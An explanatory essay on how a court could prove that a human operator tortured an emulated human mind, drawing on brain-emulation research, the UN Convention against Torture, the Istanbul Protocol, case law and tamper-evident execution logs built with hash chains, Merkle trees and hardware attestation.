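# Proving that a software mind was tortured when there is no body to examine

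## What has to be proved, and what an emulated victim lacks

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. An emulated person would live on hardware controlled by someone else, the operator, who could do things to her that no jailer can do to a prisoner, such as secretly running a second copy of her and then erasing it. Some operators might use those powers to torture. International law already defines torture, and courts have settled who must prove an accusation and to what standard, but lawmakers and judges developed that definition and those rules for victims with bodies.

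### What an emulation is, and what its operator can do

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. It calls the model an emulation only if it produces those outputs through the same internal chain of causes, down to some chosen level of detail. One example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report having none. A court would need to know which kind of model it had, because a diary model could also produce a moving account of mistreatment.

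Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the most likely way of making an emulated mind. Technicians image brain tissue under high-resolution microscopes, and software traces each neuron through the images and rebuilds the network in three dimensions, including the synapses where neurons meet. Present methods destroy the brain. The wiring alone does not determine how the cells behave, so modellers have to add functional properties from other scans, or from known links between a cell's structure and what it does, and then tune the model.

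An emulation's fidelity is how closely it matches the original brain at a stated level of detail. Linssen and Koene mention a 2008 roadmap that covered eleven levels of detail, from single molecules to whole populations of neurons. Small errors could matter a good deal to the person emulated. Linssen and Koene point out that if the tracing software misses synapses, the emulation may wake with missing or distorted memories, much like a patient with amnesia.

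A running emulation is a very long list of numbers (voltages, synaptic strengths and so on) and a set of rules for calculating what the list will be a moment later. At each step, the computer applies the rules to get a new list. Linssen and Koene note that the state of such a system is typically well defined only before and after each step, and most of the operator's powers follow from that. If he stops between two steps, he pauses her, and she should notice nothing because the machine computes nothing in the gap. If he saves the list, he has a snapshot of her complete state from which he can restart her. Loading the snapshot on a second machine creates a second person with the same memories up to that moment and a separate life afterwards. Loading an old snapshot in place of her current state returns her to the moment it was saved, with no memory of anything since.

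He can also easily edit the numbers, but to remove a chosen memory and leave the rest intact, he would have to know which numbers hold it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem, even for researchers with good maps.

An emulation's speed depends on how fast the machine computes each step. Suppose each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of the emulated person's time, so one second of her life takes 10,000 steps. A machine that computes 10,000 steps a second runs her at normal speed, and one that computes a million steps a second runs her at 100 times normal speed.

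Storing or moving a snapshot of a person would take equipment and time that other people might notice. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or one to two terabytes in all. At the same rate, the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need one to three petabytes.

### How far brain emulation has come

The fruit fly is the most advanced case among animals with complex behaviour. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Two maps from 2026 add the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Teams led from Harvard and Princeton published one in June, as Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’* reports. The other, of a male fly, followed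 in September; it covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

A map of a brain's connections is not enough to run an emulation. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said that it had connected an emulation of a whole fly brain to a simulated body (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). The simulated fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an explainer in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates the measured parts of the underlying brain model from the assumed ones. That model, published in 2024 by Philip Shiu and colleagues, takes from the map only which cells connect and at how many points. Every neuron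 follows the same simple equation, in which it accumulates current until it reaches a threshold, fires and resets. The threshold is the same for all neurons because nobody can measure each cell. The model still makes testable predictions, and tests on live flies confirmed some and contradicted others. For example, when researchers switch on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it should.

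Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* describes two further gaps in Eon's fly. The original scan covered only the brain, so the team had to link brain signals to movement patterns in a ready-made body model. The brain model also lacks plasticity, the change in connections through which brains learn, so the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories, including memories of being mistreated.

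After hobbyists connected the male fly's connectome to video games, at least one Reddit user suggested that they were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answers flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and that the fly in the rhythm game had overtrained on a single track. Anyone who can read the code can check the claim about uploading, but the claim about consciousness (having subjective experience of any kind) also depends on a view of what consciousness requires. It will be much harder to deny consciousness so flatly for a more faithful model of a human.

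Researchers have mapped and simulated parts of the mouse brain, but not a whole one. The largest volume densely reconstructed so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. The team built it from general databases of cell types and connections, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a full mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with billions of dollars for proofreading alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now describes a path to doing it in about five years for $100 million. Eon's plan to emulate a mouse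 brain within two years looks optimistic next to that estimate.

Human brain mapping is even less advanced. The largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons in it. Scale alone is no longer the obstacle, since researchers at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany have shown that a network with as many neurons and connections as the human cortex, 20 billion and 100 trillion, can run on their supercomputer. But Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports the physicist Thomas Nowotny's caution that matching the brain's size does not make a network a simulation of the brain.

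*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the newest large project, announced in November 2026, plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Imaging of that kind cannot resolve single neurons, so by the distinction above the product would be a simulation. Asimov Press offers one informed guess, that a human brain will run on a computer "likely in the next few decades". Running such a brain much faster than a biological one would be harder still, since even real-time models at the scale of a mammal's brain strain present hardware.

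### An invented case

The following case is invented. A woman lives as an emulation on servers that a government agency runs, and she knows a passphrase the agency wants. One Friday an agency officer (the operator) takes a stored snapshot of her and secretly starts a copy from it. He cuts the copy off from everyone she knows and leaves her only a line of text asking for the passphrase. He runs her at 100 times normal speed for 72 hours, which for her is 300 days. When he spends one minute typing a question, she waits an hour and forty minutes for it. On Monday he deletes the copy.

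The woman who survives is another copy. The agency restored her from a snapshot taken before the interrogation, so she remembers nothing of it. She learns what happened from an anonymous message and makes a complaint. The agency holds the servers, any remaining snapshots, and the execution log, which records what program ran, when, at what speed and on what inputs.

The case assumes technology that does not exist, including a high-fidelity emulation with working memory. It also assumes that the law protects emulated people as it protects everyone else, which is not guaranteed. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin discuss *Upload*, a television comedy in which companies host the minds of the dead and can edit, throttle or delete them. The characters gave up their legal personhood in the terms of service before the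 upload, so they have no recourse afterwards, even if the company breaks its own terms. Under such a legal system, the complaint would fail at the outset because the complainant would have no legal rights.

### The facts that make up torture

Article 1 of the United Nations Convention against Torture (1984) defines torture as the intentional infliction of "severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental" on a person. The purpose must be something like getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing, or the reason must be based on discrimination. A public official, or someone acting in an official capacity, must inflict the suffering, instigate it, or consent or acquiesce to it. The definition excludes suffering that arises only from lawful sanctions.

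Mental suffering is enough under the article, which does not require an injury, so a victim's lack of a body does not take her outside the definition. It does deprive her of evidence, more for some of the facts that a complainant or prosecutor must establish than for others.

The evidence must show *that the events happened*. Wounds on a body are evidence outside the torturer's own records, and the torturer cannot easily erase them. OHCHR's *Istanbul Protocol* (2022), the standard manual for investigators, has a chapter on physical evidence that covers skin, face, chest and abdomen, and the deleted copy has none of these. Examining the surviving copy would not help, because her state predates the interrogation. But an emulation needs a machine to run it, and such machines ordinarily keep records. A complete and accurate log would show every input and the start and end of the run to the second,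 which is more than any prison register records, but the agency keeps the log and could falsify it.

Prisoners with bodies sometimes recognise their torturer's face or voice. An emulated prisoner perceives only what the operator feeds her, so he can appear to her as anyone, or only as text. The log may name an account, but an investigator must still prove who was using it, and several people may share it. The torturer's official status is easier to show in these cases because the servers belong to the state.

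The lack of a body causes the most difficulty in proving that the treatment caused *severe pain or suffering*. A court never asks whether a human complainant can feel, but the operator can say that the copy lacked sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad), and no accepted test would settle the point. If the court accepts that the copy could feel, severity is less difficult to prove. She spent 300 days alone with one repeated question, which is a long time. That is the right figure to use, rather than the time that passed in the office, because the law is concerned with what the victim went through. A snapshot from the middle of the interrogation would also let experts examine the complete state of her brain at that moment, which is impossible with a human victim. In the invented case the operator deleted the copy, so one of the first things to find out is whether he or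 the system saved such a snapshot.

The prosecution must prove that the operator inflicted the suffering intentionally and for a purpose. The absence of a body mostly helps here. Someone accused of torturing a human prisoner can claim that the prisoner fell, or that a struggle got out of hand, but nobody isolates a copy at 100 times normal speed by accident. The operator had to choose the snapshot, close the channels to other people, set the speed and later order the deletion. If the records survive, they show each of these choices as a timestamped command. The questions about the passphrase establish the purpose.

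The operator's one remaining serious reply is that he thought of the copy as a program and did not mean to make anyone suffer. A prosecutor would answer that isolation works as an interrogation method only on somebody it wears down, so he must have expected it to hurt. The operator could then say that he expected the copy, without feeling anything, to behave like a woman worn down by isolation and give up the passphrase as she would. That position is self-serving but coherent, so the doubt about sentience also affects the question of intent.

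### Who has to prove it, and how surely

The burden of proof is the duty of one side to establish a fact or lose on it. It normally falls on the prosecutor in a criminal trial and the claimant in a civil one. The standard of proof is how sure the court must be before it treats the fact as established. For a criminal conviction, common-law courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means that no sensible alternative explanation remains for any element of the crime. For most civil claims in those courts, the claimant need only show that a fact is more likely true than not.

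The two standards differ widely when several uncertain facts must all be true. Suppose an investigator is 80% sure of each of the four facts above, and the facts are independent. The chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A civil claim could still succeed, because civil courts usually consider the elements one at a time and each is more likely than not. A criminal case would fail at the first element, because 80% leaves reasonable doubt.

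A criminal trial also differs from a case against a state in what must be proved. The prosecutor must show that a particular officer ran the copy and what was in his mind when he did, and the officer may go to prison if convicted. A human rights court or a United Nations committee decides whether a state broke its obligations. It can find against the state without naming the officer, provided that the state is answerable for whoever did it. It can also find against the state for failing to investigate, because the Convention separately requires a prompt and impartial investigation wherever there is reasonable ground to believe that torture took place.

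The European Court of Human Rights requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt" when an applicant accuses a state of torture. It has explained that it uses the phrase differently from national criminal courts, because it rules on a state's responsibility under a treaty and not on anyone's guilt. It accepts inferences from the surrounding facts if they are strong and consistent with one another.

The choice of forum may decide the outcome for the surviving woman. If the evidence shows that a copy of her ran in isolation for 72 hours on the agency's servers, but not who typed the commands, the officer will probably avoid conviction, while her case against the state can go ahead.

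## How torture is documented now when it leaves no marks

Torturers often take care to leave no marks on the body. They half-drown prisoners, keep them awake or isolate them. Doctors and lawyers have spent decades developing ways to document the effects, and an investigator with an emulated victim would start from their methods. Those methods require a body to examine, or at least a victim a clinician can talk to, but the deleted copy in the invented case has no body and can no longer be interviewed.

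### The Istanbul Protocol, step by step

The Istanbul Protocol goes back to 1996, when a small group of health professionals worked with legal and human rights experts on the first international standards for documenting torture. More than 180 experts from 51 countries worked on the 2022 edition. Iacopino, Haar, Heisler and colleagues (2022) write in *Istanbul Protocol 2022 empowers health professionals to end torture* that the protocol was revised partly because some countries had cleared torturers on the grounds that their victims had no physical or psychological findings.

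An evaluation begins with the victim's history. The clinician confirms the person's identity, explains that she is there to examine him, not treat him, and asks for consent. Police and prison staff should leave the room, and she can call off the evaluation if they refuse. She asks about his life before the arrest, and about earlier injuries and illnesses so that she can tell old damage from new. He then describes the detention and torture in his own words. She asks about particular methods only after that, because a question that suggests a form of abuse can encourage embellishment. OHCHR lists 26 groups of methods, from beatings and electric shocks to solitary confinement and the loss of any sense of time. It also warns against using the list as a checklist, because several methods together do more harm than a list of separate injuries would suggest.

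The examination has a physical and a psychological part. A doctor checks the whole body, photographs and draws any injuries, orders tests where useful, and assesses what the person can no longer do. Even if the skin shows no marks, a bone scan may reveal damage from prolonged beatings. In the psychological part, the clinician records current complaints, compares the person's mental health before and after the alleged torture, assesses their mental state and social functioning, and may add psychological tests.

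She then has to interpret the findings by stating how well they fit the allegation. OHCHR sets out five levels of consistency:

- *Not consistent with*: the alleged torture could not have caused the finding.
- *Consistent with*: the alleged torture could have caused the finding, but the finding is non-specific and has many other possible causes.
- *Highly consistent with*: the alleged torture could have caused the finding, and there are few other possible causes.
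- *Typical of*: this type of torture usually produces the finding, but there are other possible causes.
- *Diagnostic of*: nothing except the events described could have caused the finding.

Clinicians seldom use the top two levels for psychological evidence, partly because people react differently to the same treatment. Reports on victims with no physical injuries therefore rarely go above "highly consistent".

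Finally, the clinician gives an opinion on all the clinical evidence together, in the same five terms. The overall level is normally the highest that any single finding reached, and it can be higher if many findings support the same conclusion. OHCHR treats a report without this opinion as deficient. But the clinician should not write "more likely than not" or "beyond a reasonable doubt", because those are conclusions for a judge, who has other evidence to consider. For example, a burn may be highly consistent with torture, but the judge may also hear from three witnesses who saw it happen in a kitchen.

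A clinician who suspects that someone has faked symptoms or arranged his own injuries should have a colleague conduct further interviews, and should report the possibility only if both agree. She need not discuss faking if no evidence points to it.

The absence of findings does not show that nothing happened. Most injuries heal within weeks and many torturers choose methods that leave no trace, so OHCHR rejects any use of the Protocol to prove that an act did not take place. Still, if a method nearly always leaves bruises for a week and a competent doctor finds none the next day, the allegation is less likely to be true. But the surviving woman in the invented case would have no findings whether or not the agency ran the copy, because her snapshot is older than the interrogation.

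### How a court weighed two explanations for the same scars

A court must still choose between the causes that the consistency scale doesn't rule out. The UK Supreme Court's *KV (Sri Lanka) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2019) concerns a Tamil asylum seeker who said that government forces had tortured him in 2009 to find out where the Tamil Tigers, a separatist armed group, kept their gold. He had five long scars on his back and two shorter ones on his right arm, and nobody disputed that a hot metal rod had made them.

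A man said that his captors burned his arm while he was conscious, and burned his back after he fainted from the pain. Dr Zapata-Bravo, who examined him, found that the scars on his back were parallel with precise edges, while those on his arm were irregular and blurred. A conscious person flinches even when held down, and the movement blurs the burn. The difference between the scars therefore matched the man's account, and the doctor called his findings "highly consistent" with it.

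Two judges in the Court of Appeal thought a doctor had gone too far by saying whether scars fitted the story of how the burns happened. They thought he could say only that a hot rod had caused the scars. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, because confirming the hot rod would have added little, whereas the match between the scars and the story was of real help. By the same reasoning, an expert on emulations could say both that a copy ran at 100 times normal speed and whether the pattern of inputs and pauses fits the alleged interrogation.

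The tribunal that first weighed the medical evidence found only two real possibilities. Either KV's captors had tortured him, or he had asked someone to burn him to support a false claim, which lawyers call self-infliction by proxy. It doubted other parts of his story, such as his escape, and rejected his claim of torture. UKSC Blog's *KV (Sri Lanka) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* explains that the tribunal was right to consider self-infliction by proxy but failed to take into account how unlikely it was, given the evidence of extensive torture by Sri Lankan forces at the time and the near absence of evidence that asylum seekers had themselves wounded.

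Suppose, for illustration, that of every 100 asylum seekers with such burns, 99 were tortured and one arranged the burning. Medical evidence that fits both explanations equally well leaves the odds of torture at 99 to 1. For the odds to fall to even, the other evidence would have to be 99 times as likely to come from a man who arranged his burns as from one who was tortured. Doubts about an escape story are far weaker evidence than that, because genuine victims also misremember and exaggerate.

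The medical evidence also fit the proxy theory less well than it fit torture. UK Human Rights Blog's *Self-inflicted torture by proxy* (2019) describes the proxy theory as the claim that the man was burned under anaesthetic. Anaesthetic would explain the sharp edges of the burns on his back but not the blurred edges of those on his arm, since he would presumably have used it from the start if he had it.

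The argument from rarity depends on how much pain and risk is involved in faking the evidence. Few people have themselves branded, because it is agonising and dangerous. Adding lines to an execution log involves no such pain or danger, so a court could not assume that false logs are rare and would have to ask who was able to write to them. In the invented case only the agency could, and it had little reason to invent evidence of torture by its own officer and a much better reason to remove such evidence.

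### What counts as psychological torture

The officer in the invented case used isolation, not burns. Nils Melzer, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture, examined such methods in the UN Human Rights Council's *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2020). He defines psychological torture as any method or circumstance designed to inflict severe mental suffering for a purpose, "without using the conduit or effect of severe physical pain or suffering".

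Melzer distinguishes psychological torture from the looser terms "no marks" torture, in which the torturer avoids visible traces, and "no touch" torture, in which he avoids direct contact. Either can still work through physical pain. Waterboarding and beating with insulated objects are physical torture meant to leave no marks, though an experienced forensic doctor can often find swelling or abrasions for days or weeks afterwards. Extreme cold and deafening noise are physical torture without touch if they cause severe physical pain.

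All torture of an emulated victim would be "no touch", but it would not all be psychological. Assuming that the emulation can feel at all, an operator might cause it severe physical pain, even without skin, by activating the emulated neurons that signal a burn. The Convention prohibits both physical and psychological torture, so the distinction would affect the search for evidence but not the operator's guilt. An investigator would look for artificial signals in the pain pathways in the burn case and for missing human contact in the invented case.

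Melzer reports that some states define torture more narrowly than the Convention does, either leaving out mental suffering or counting it only if it comes from physical pain, a threat of imminent death or a profound disruption of the mind. The Committee against Torture, which monitors the Convention, rejects these limits, but a prosecutor in one of those states would still have to follow the national statute.

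Melzer's account of intention weakens the officer's claim that he took the copy for an unfeeling program. Under that account, a torturer need not want the victim to suffer, as long as severe suffering was a reasonably foreseeable result of what he did on purpose. The officer would therefore have to explain why nobody in his position could have foreseen the suffering, not only why he did not. A national criminal court might be more lenient and consider what he actually believed.

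Melzer groups the methods by the psychological need each attacks: security, self-determination, dignity and identity, orientation in one's surroundings, social and emotional contact, and trust in the community. International standards define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. Melzer says international law regards more than 15 consecutive days of it as torture or other ill-treatment.

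The copy ran at 100 times normal speed, so she spent 300 days alone in her own time while three days passed in the office. Her 300 days are 20 times the 15-day limit, but the three office days are well within it. At that speed, an operator could exceed the limit in a morning, because 15 days of her life pass in 3.6 hours. The people who set the limit had no reason to say whose time counts, but her own time is the right measure here too.

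### Whether mental methods cause as much suffering

Melzer, citing the psychiatrist Metin Başoğlu, states that psychological and physical methods have been shown to cause equally severe suffering. To test such a claim, researchers have to ask survivors how bad each method was, as Başoğlu's interview for torture survivors does. *Beyond torture checklists* (Pérez-Sales, González-Rubio and colleagues, 2021) describes the interview as covering 44 kinds of event, with a five-point rating of the distress each caused. The paper adds that its designers made it for the Balkans, so nobody knows how well it works where torturers use other methods.

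*Household exposure to violence and human rights violations in western Bangladesh (II)* compared later effects in 224 victims. Of these, 46 had suffered only "basic" methods such as beating, kicking and blindfolding, 41 had suffered basic and psychological methods, 35 basic and severe physical methods, and 102 all three. The groups did not differ detectably in emotional well-being, grip strength or balance. This only weakly supports the claim of equal suffering, because no group had experienced psychological methods alone and the study measured the victims' later condition, which may be a poor measure of how much they suffered at the time.

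Torturers usually combine methods, which makes it difficult to trace an effect to any one of them. *Reported Methods, Distributions, and Frequencies of Torture Globally*, a meta-analysis of 266 studies, estimates that each victim experienced 3.6 methods on average. *Torture and Maltreatment in Prison*, a 2023 review, notes that there is little research on the mental health effects of psychological interrogation methods in particular.

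Pérez-Sales and Petersen (2023), in *Forensic Assessment of Psychological Torture*, discuss a study of 200 survivors from the Basque Country. Threats were among the three methods that survivors most often named as their breaking point. Some had endured pain or suffocation with a plastic bag and gave way only when interrogators made believable threats against a parent, partner or child. After two weeks of total isolation, a survivor from Iran asked his guards to hit him.

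This evidence is enough to reject the idea that mental methods are a mild form of torture, but it does not establish that each one is as severe as each physical method. A court in the invented case would not need them to be equally severe, because the legal test is whether the copy's isolation caused severe suffering.

### Scoring the treatment as well as the after-effects

The Torturing Environment Scale, which Pérez-Sales developed to complement the Istanbul Protocol, groups the torturers' actions by the human function they attacked. It has 72 items in four sections. The main section has 44 items on the victim's treatment, in eight blocks each scored from 0 to 16. The other sections have ten items on how torturer and victim dealt with each other, six on the legal criteria in the Convention, and twelve on medical and psychological findings.

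Pérez-Sales and colleagues tested the scale on 201 survivors drawn at random from the Basque Government's records of torture. The survivors had spent a median of four days in incommunicado detention, on average about 20 years before the study. A psychiatrist or psychologist interviewed each survivor, a doctor assessed them independently, and the two then completed the scale together.

The scores differed between groups roughly as the researchers expected. Men had a median of 8 for pain, against 6 for women, while women scored higher for attacks on identity (6 against 4) and on sexual integrity (3 against 0). Pain scores were 8 for people detained by the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, 6 for those detained by the National Police and 4 for those detained by the Basque regional police. For people detained since 2000, the median for attacks on identity was 6, up from 4 in earlier decades.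 The researchers had also expected physical pain to decline over time, but it did not.

Trained experts agreed closely when they rated the same case, with a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The blocks were less reliable. Omega, which approaches 1 when the items in a block measure the same thing, ranged from 0.72 for identity to 0.44 for fear. It was 0.48 for belonging, perhaps because all the detainees had been held incommunicado and so had similar scores.

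Everyone in the study had survived torture, so the study shows that the scale can distinguish patterns of torture, but not that it can distinguish torture from lawful detention. The study also provides no score above which a court should find torture. Pérez-Sales and colleagues warn that the scale does not measure suffering, so nobody should use it to argue that one victim suffered more than another.

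The blocks are still a useful way of organising the facts of the invented case:

| Block | Examples of what it covers | Facts in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual manipulation | Sleep, sense of time, sensory deprivation | A line of text was her only input, and she waited an hour and forty minutes while the officer typed for one minute |
| Fear | Threats, lack of information, near-death | No news of her situation; no known threats |
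| Pain | Beatings, exhausting exercise | None known |
| Extreme pain, mutilation, death | Extreme pain, mutilation, brain damage | The officer deleted her, which none of the items describes |
| Sexual integrity | Humiliation, assault, rape | None known |
| Attachment and belonging | Solitary confinement, broken social bonds | No contact with anyone she knew for 300 days of her time |
| Identity | Helplessness, guilt, shame | Helplessness is likely, but the inputs alone cannot confirm it |
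| Coercive interrogation | Conditions and style of questioning, deception | Complete isolation, with the same demand throughout |

Turning this table into a score would be wrong, because nobody has validated the scale for emulations and her 300 days are far outside the experience of survivors who typically spent four days in custody. The table does show an investigator which facts to look for. A complete log would contain those on context, belonging and interrogation as inputs or commands. Experts use the scale to assess survivors, so it has no item for killing the victim, and a prosecutor might have to charge the deletion as a separate crime.

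### Protocols for particular methods

*Three Protocols for the Medico-Legal Documentation of Psychological Torture* (Søndergaard, Brasholt and Pérez-Sales, 2024) brings together guides to documenting sleep deprivation, solitary confinement and threats. The developers, led by DIGNITY, the Danish Institute Against Torture, reviewed legal standards and health research and discussed them with international experts. Partners in Israel and Ukraine have pilot-tested the guides on sleep deprivation and threats to some extent. Søndergaard and colleagues mention no pilot test of the guide on solitary confinement, the one most relevant to the invented case.

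Pérez-Sales and Petersen summarise two of the guides. For sleep deprivation, the assessor asks how the person slept before detention, then works out the hours of unbroken sleep in custody and the length of the longest interrogation. She checks these figures against detention records if there are any. She also asks the person to rate several effects, including physical pain and psychological suffering, from 0 to 100. For threats, she asks which one affected the person most and why, and whether he expected the torturer to carry it out. She then looks for a link between what the threat was about and the symptoms. For example, a man whose interrogator threatened his daughter may panic whenever she is late home.

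A faithful emulation of a human brain would presumably need sleep. It is unclear from the description of the invented case whether the copy slept in those 300 days, and an investigator should find out. Pérez-Sales and Petersen cite a recommendation that deliberately restricting someone to less than six hours of continuous sleep be considered degrading treatment, which could amount to torture if prolonged. At 100 times normal speed, six hours of sleep take 3.6 minutes of machine time.

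### What would work for an emulated victim

The methods that examine the torturer's conduct apply to a software mind almost unchanged. Melzer's definition, the main section of the Torturing Environment Scale and the check against detention records all depend on facts about treatment. For some of these facts, a genuine log would be better evidence than a prisoner's memory. OHCHR notes that victims often cannot say how long a session lasted, because torture disorients them. The rules for writing an opinion also apply, including the ban on using judicial standards of proof and the caution about absent findings.

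Most of the clinical examination needs substitutes when the patient is an emulation. A clinician can normally confirm identity with a name and date of birth, but two copies of the same woman will give the same answers, and only one may have been interrogated. The clinician would have to establish which snapshot the patient came from and when it was running. Records of the emulation's internal state would replace photographs and bone scans. An earlier snapshot could replace the history of old injuries, and would be a better baseline than doctors usually have, since they mostly rely on what patients and relatives remember. Psychological tests might work unchanged, but their normal ranges come from people with bodies, and someone would have to show that they also hold for emulations.

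Experts could not use the top two levels of the consistency scale, at least at first. "Typical of" requires knowledge of what a kind of torture usually leaves behind, and nobody has examined an emulated victim. "Diagnostic of" requires that nothing else could have produced the finding, but someone able to edit the emulation's data could insert any finding, even a memory of torture. An expert could still reach "highly consistent" by showing that nobody had the access or the knowledge to fake the finding, though that evidence would have to come from a computer specialist rather than a clinician.

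Physical examination fails, and in the invented case, examining the surviving woman cannot show what the copy felt either. She may well have nightmares after learning that someone kept a copy of her alone for 300 days and then deleted it. A clinician who did not know the date of her snapshot might attribute the nightmares to the interrogation itself, when they would come from learning about the copy's isolation.

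If a snapshot from the middle of the interrogation exists, a clinician could interview the person who was actually in isolation. Someone would first have to restart her, and she would wake believing the interrogation was still going on. The Istanbul Protocol requires her informed consent to the evaluation, but nobody can ask for it until she is running.

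## Securing execution logs and showing that they are genuine

In the invented case, the evidence against the officer depends heavily on an execution log that his own agency holds and could have rewritten. Engineers can make later changes to a log detectable if someone sets up the protection before the run begins. They have no comparable way to guarantee that the entries were true when the machine wrote them, or that the log covers every run.

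### What the log would have to record

The log must first show which mind was run. It should identify the snapshot by a fingerprint computed from its contents rather than by file name, because anyone can rename a file. An investigator could match this fingerprint against the agency's other snapshots of the woman to show that the copy was of her. The log should also give the version and settings of the emulation software, since an officer who had run her at low fidelity could later argue that the thing on his server was no longer a person.

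The log shows how fast she ran if it records the number of steps the machine computed, the outside time they took, and the amount of her time that each step covers. Running her for 72 hours at 100 times normal speed takes about 259 billion steps if each step covers a tenth of a millisecond. A log that records only the speed setting is weaker evidence, because the machine may have run slower than the setting.

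The log should record every input and everything the copy wrote back, with the time of each. In this case, the long gaps between inputs are the evidence of isolation. The log should also record every command to pause her, load an older snapshot or edit her state. For each edit, it should keep the changed values from before and after, because an edit could remove a memory she would otherwise have testified about. For the deletion, it should show which files were deleted, who ordered it, and whether backups still exist.

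The log should also record how the officer logged in, to help tie the account to him alone. A physical security key that only he carries, together with a door record that puts him in the building, is much stronger evidence that he used the account than a password the whole office knows.

Even a perfect log would not show what she felt during the run, because a program that felt nothing could produce the same entries. Evidence about suffering has to come from her replies, her internal states, or a replay if the snapshot survives.

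### Making later changes visible

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single character gives a different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash, has about 10^77 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so each hash depends on that entry and every earlier one. A toy version that can be worked by hand adds the number in the entry to the previous hash (or 0 for the first entry), squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the officer later changes the speed in the second entry from 100 to 1, so that the log shows three days of isolation instead of 300.

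| Entry | Genuine log | Hash | Altered log | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start snapshot 17 | 17² = 289 | 289 | 17² = 289 | 289 |
| 2. Set speed to 100 (altered to 1) | (100 + 289)² = 151,321 | 321 | (1 + 289)² = 84,100 | 100 |
| 3. Delete copy after 72 hours | (72 + 321)² = 154,449 | 449 | (72 + 100)² = 29,584 | 584 |

If the officer changes only the entry, an examiner who recalculates the second hash gets 100 where the log has 321, and knows that someone altered the entry or its hash. If the officer also recalculates the hashes from that point on, the false log is consistent and ends in 584. The examiner could then expose it only if someone outside the agency had kept the original final hash, 449.

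The toy hash is easy to defeat. If the officer also changes the 72 in the third entry to 293, the sum is 393 again and the chain ends in 449 as before. With SHA-256, he would have no practical way to find a compensating change.

A chain is awkward when most of the log is secret, because checking one entry against the final hash requires every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. Suppose there are eight entries and the agency must prove that the third is genuine. It hands over that entry, the hash of the fourth, the joint hash of the first two and the joint hash of the last four. The examiner combines them and checks that the result equals the root.

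The number of hashes in such a proof grows very slowly as the log gets longer. Even if the log had one entry for each of the 259 billion steps in the invented case, a proof would need only 38 hashes, or just over a kilobyte. With such a proof, the agency could disclose only the command that set the speed, and the woman could prove one message without exposing the rest.

Both structures need a witness outside the agency. This is usually a timestamping service, which receives the latest hash and signs a statement of when it arrived. The service doesn't receive the entries themselves, so confidentiality is not a good reason for the agency to refuse. The agency could also publish the hash in a newspaper or on a public ledger. Either way, if the agency later changes the entries the hash covers, they will no longer match a record outside its control.

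A timestamp shows only that the entries existed by a certain time. To show that nobody prepared them long before, the software can include something unpredictable in the log, such as that day's closing share prices, much as kidnappers photograph a hostage with a newspaper. If the software sends out a hash every hour, the officer has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries, and an hour at 100 times normal speed is more than four days of the copy's life. The software should therefore send hashes more often during faster runs.

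Outside timestamps do not show what software produced the log. Hardware attestation addresses that, in five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate that lets anyone check its signatures.
2. When the machine loads the emulation software, the chip calculates the software's hash.
3. An outside checker sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the software's hash and the random number together.
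5. The checker verifies the signature, uses the random number to rule out an old statement, and compares the hash with that of a version that independent experts have examined.

If the examined version includes the logging code, the officer cannot remove that code without changing the hash. Attestation does not show that the software is free of bugs, and it identifies inputs only if the attested program records them.

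### How an operator could defeat the scheme

A hash chain protects an entry only after someone has written it. If the officer falsely labels the run "storage test" on Friday evening, later checks will confirm only that the label dates from Friday evening and that nobody has altered it. The best defence is to have attested software fill in as much as possible, including the snapshot's hash, the step count and the inputs, and to treat any text the officer typed as his own claim. Even then, the software may take the time from a clock the agency controls, so a careful examiner would check the recorded time against the outside timestamps.

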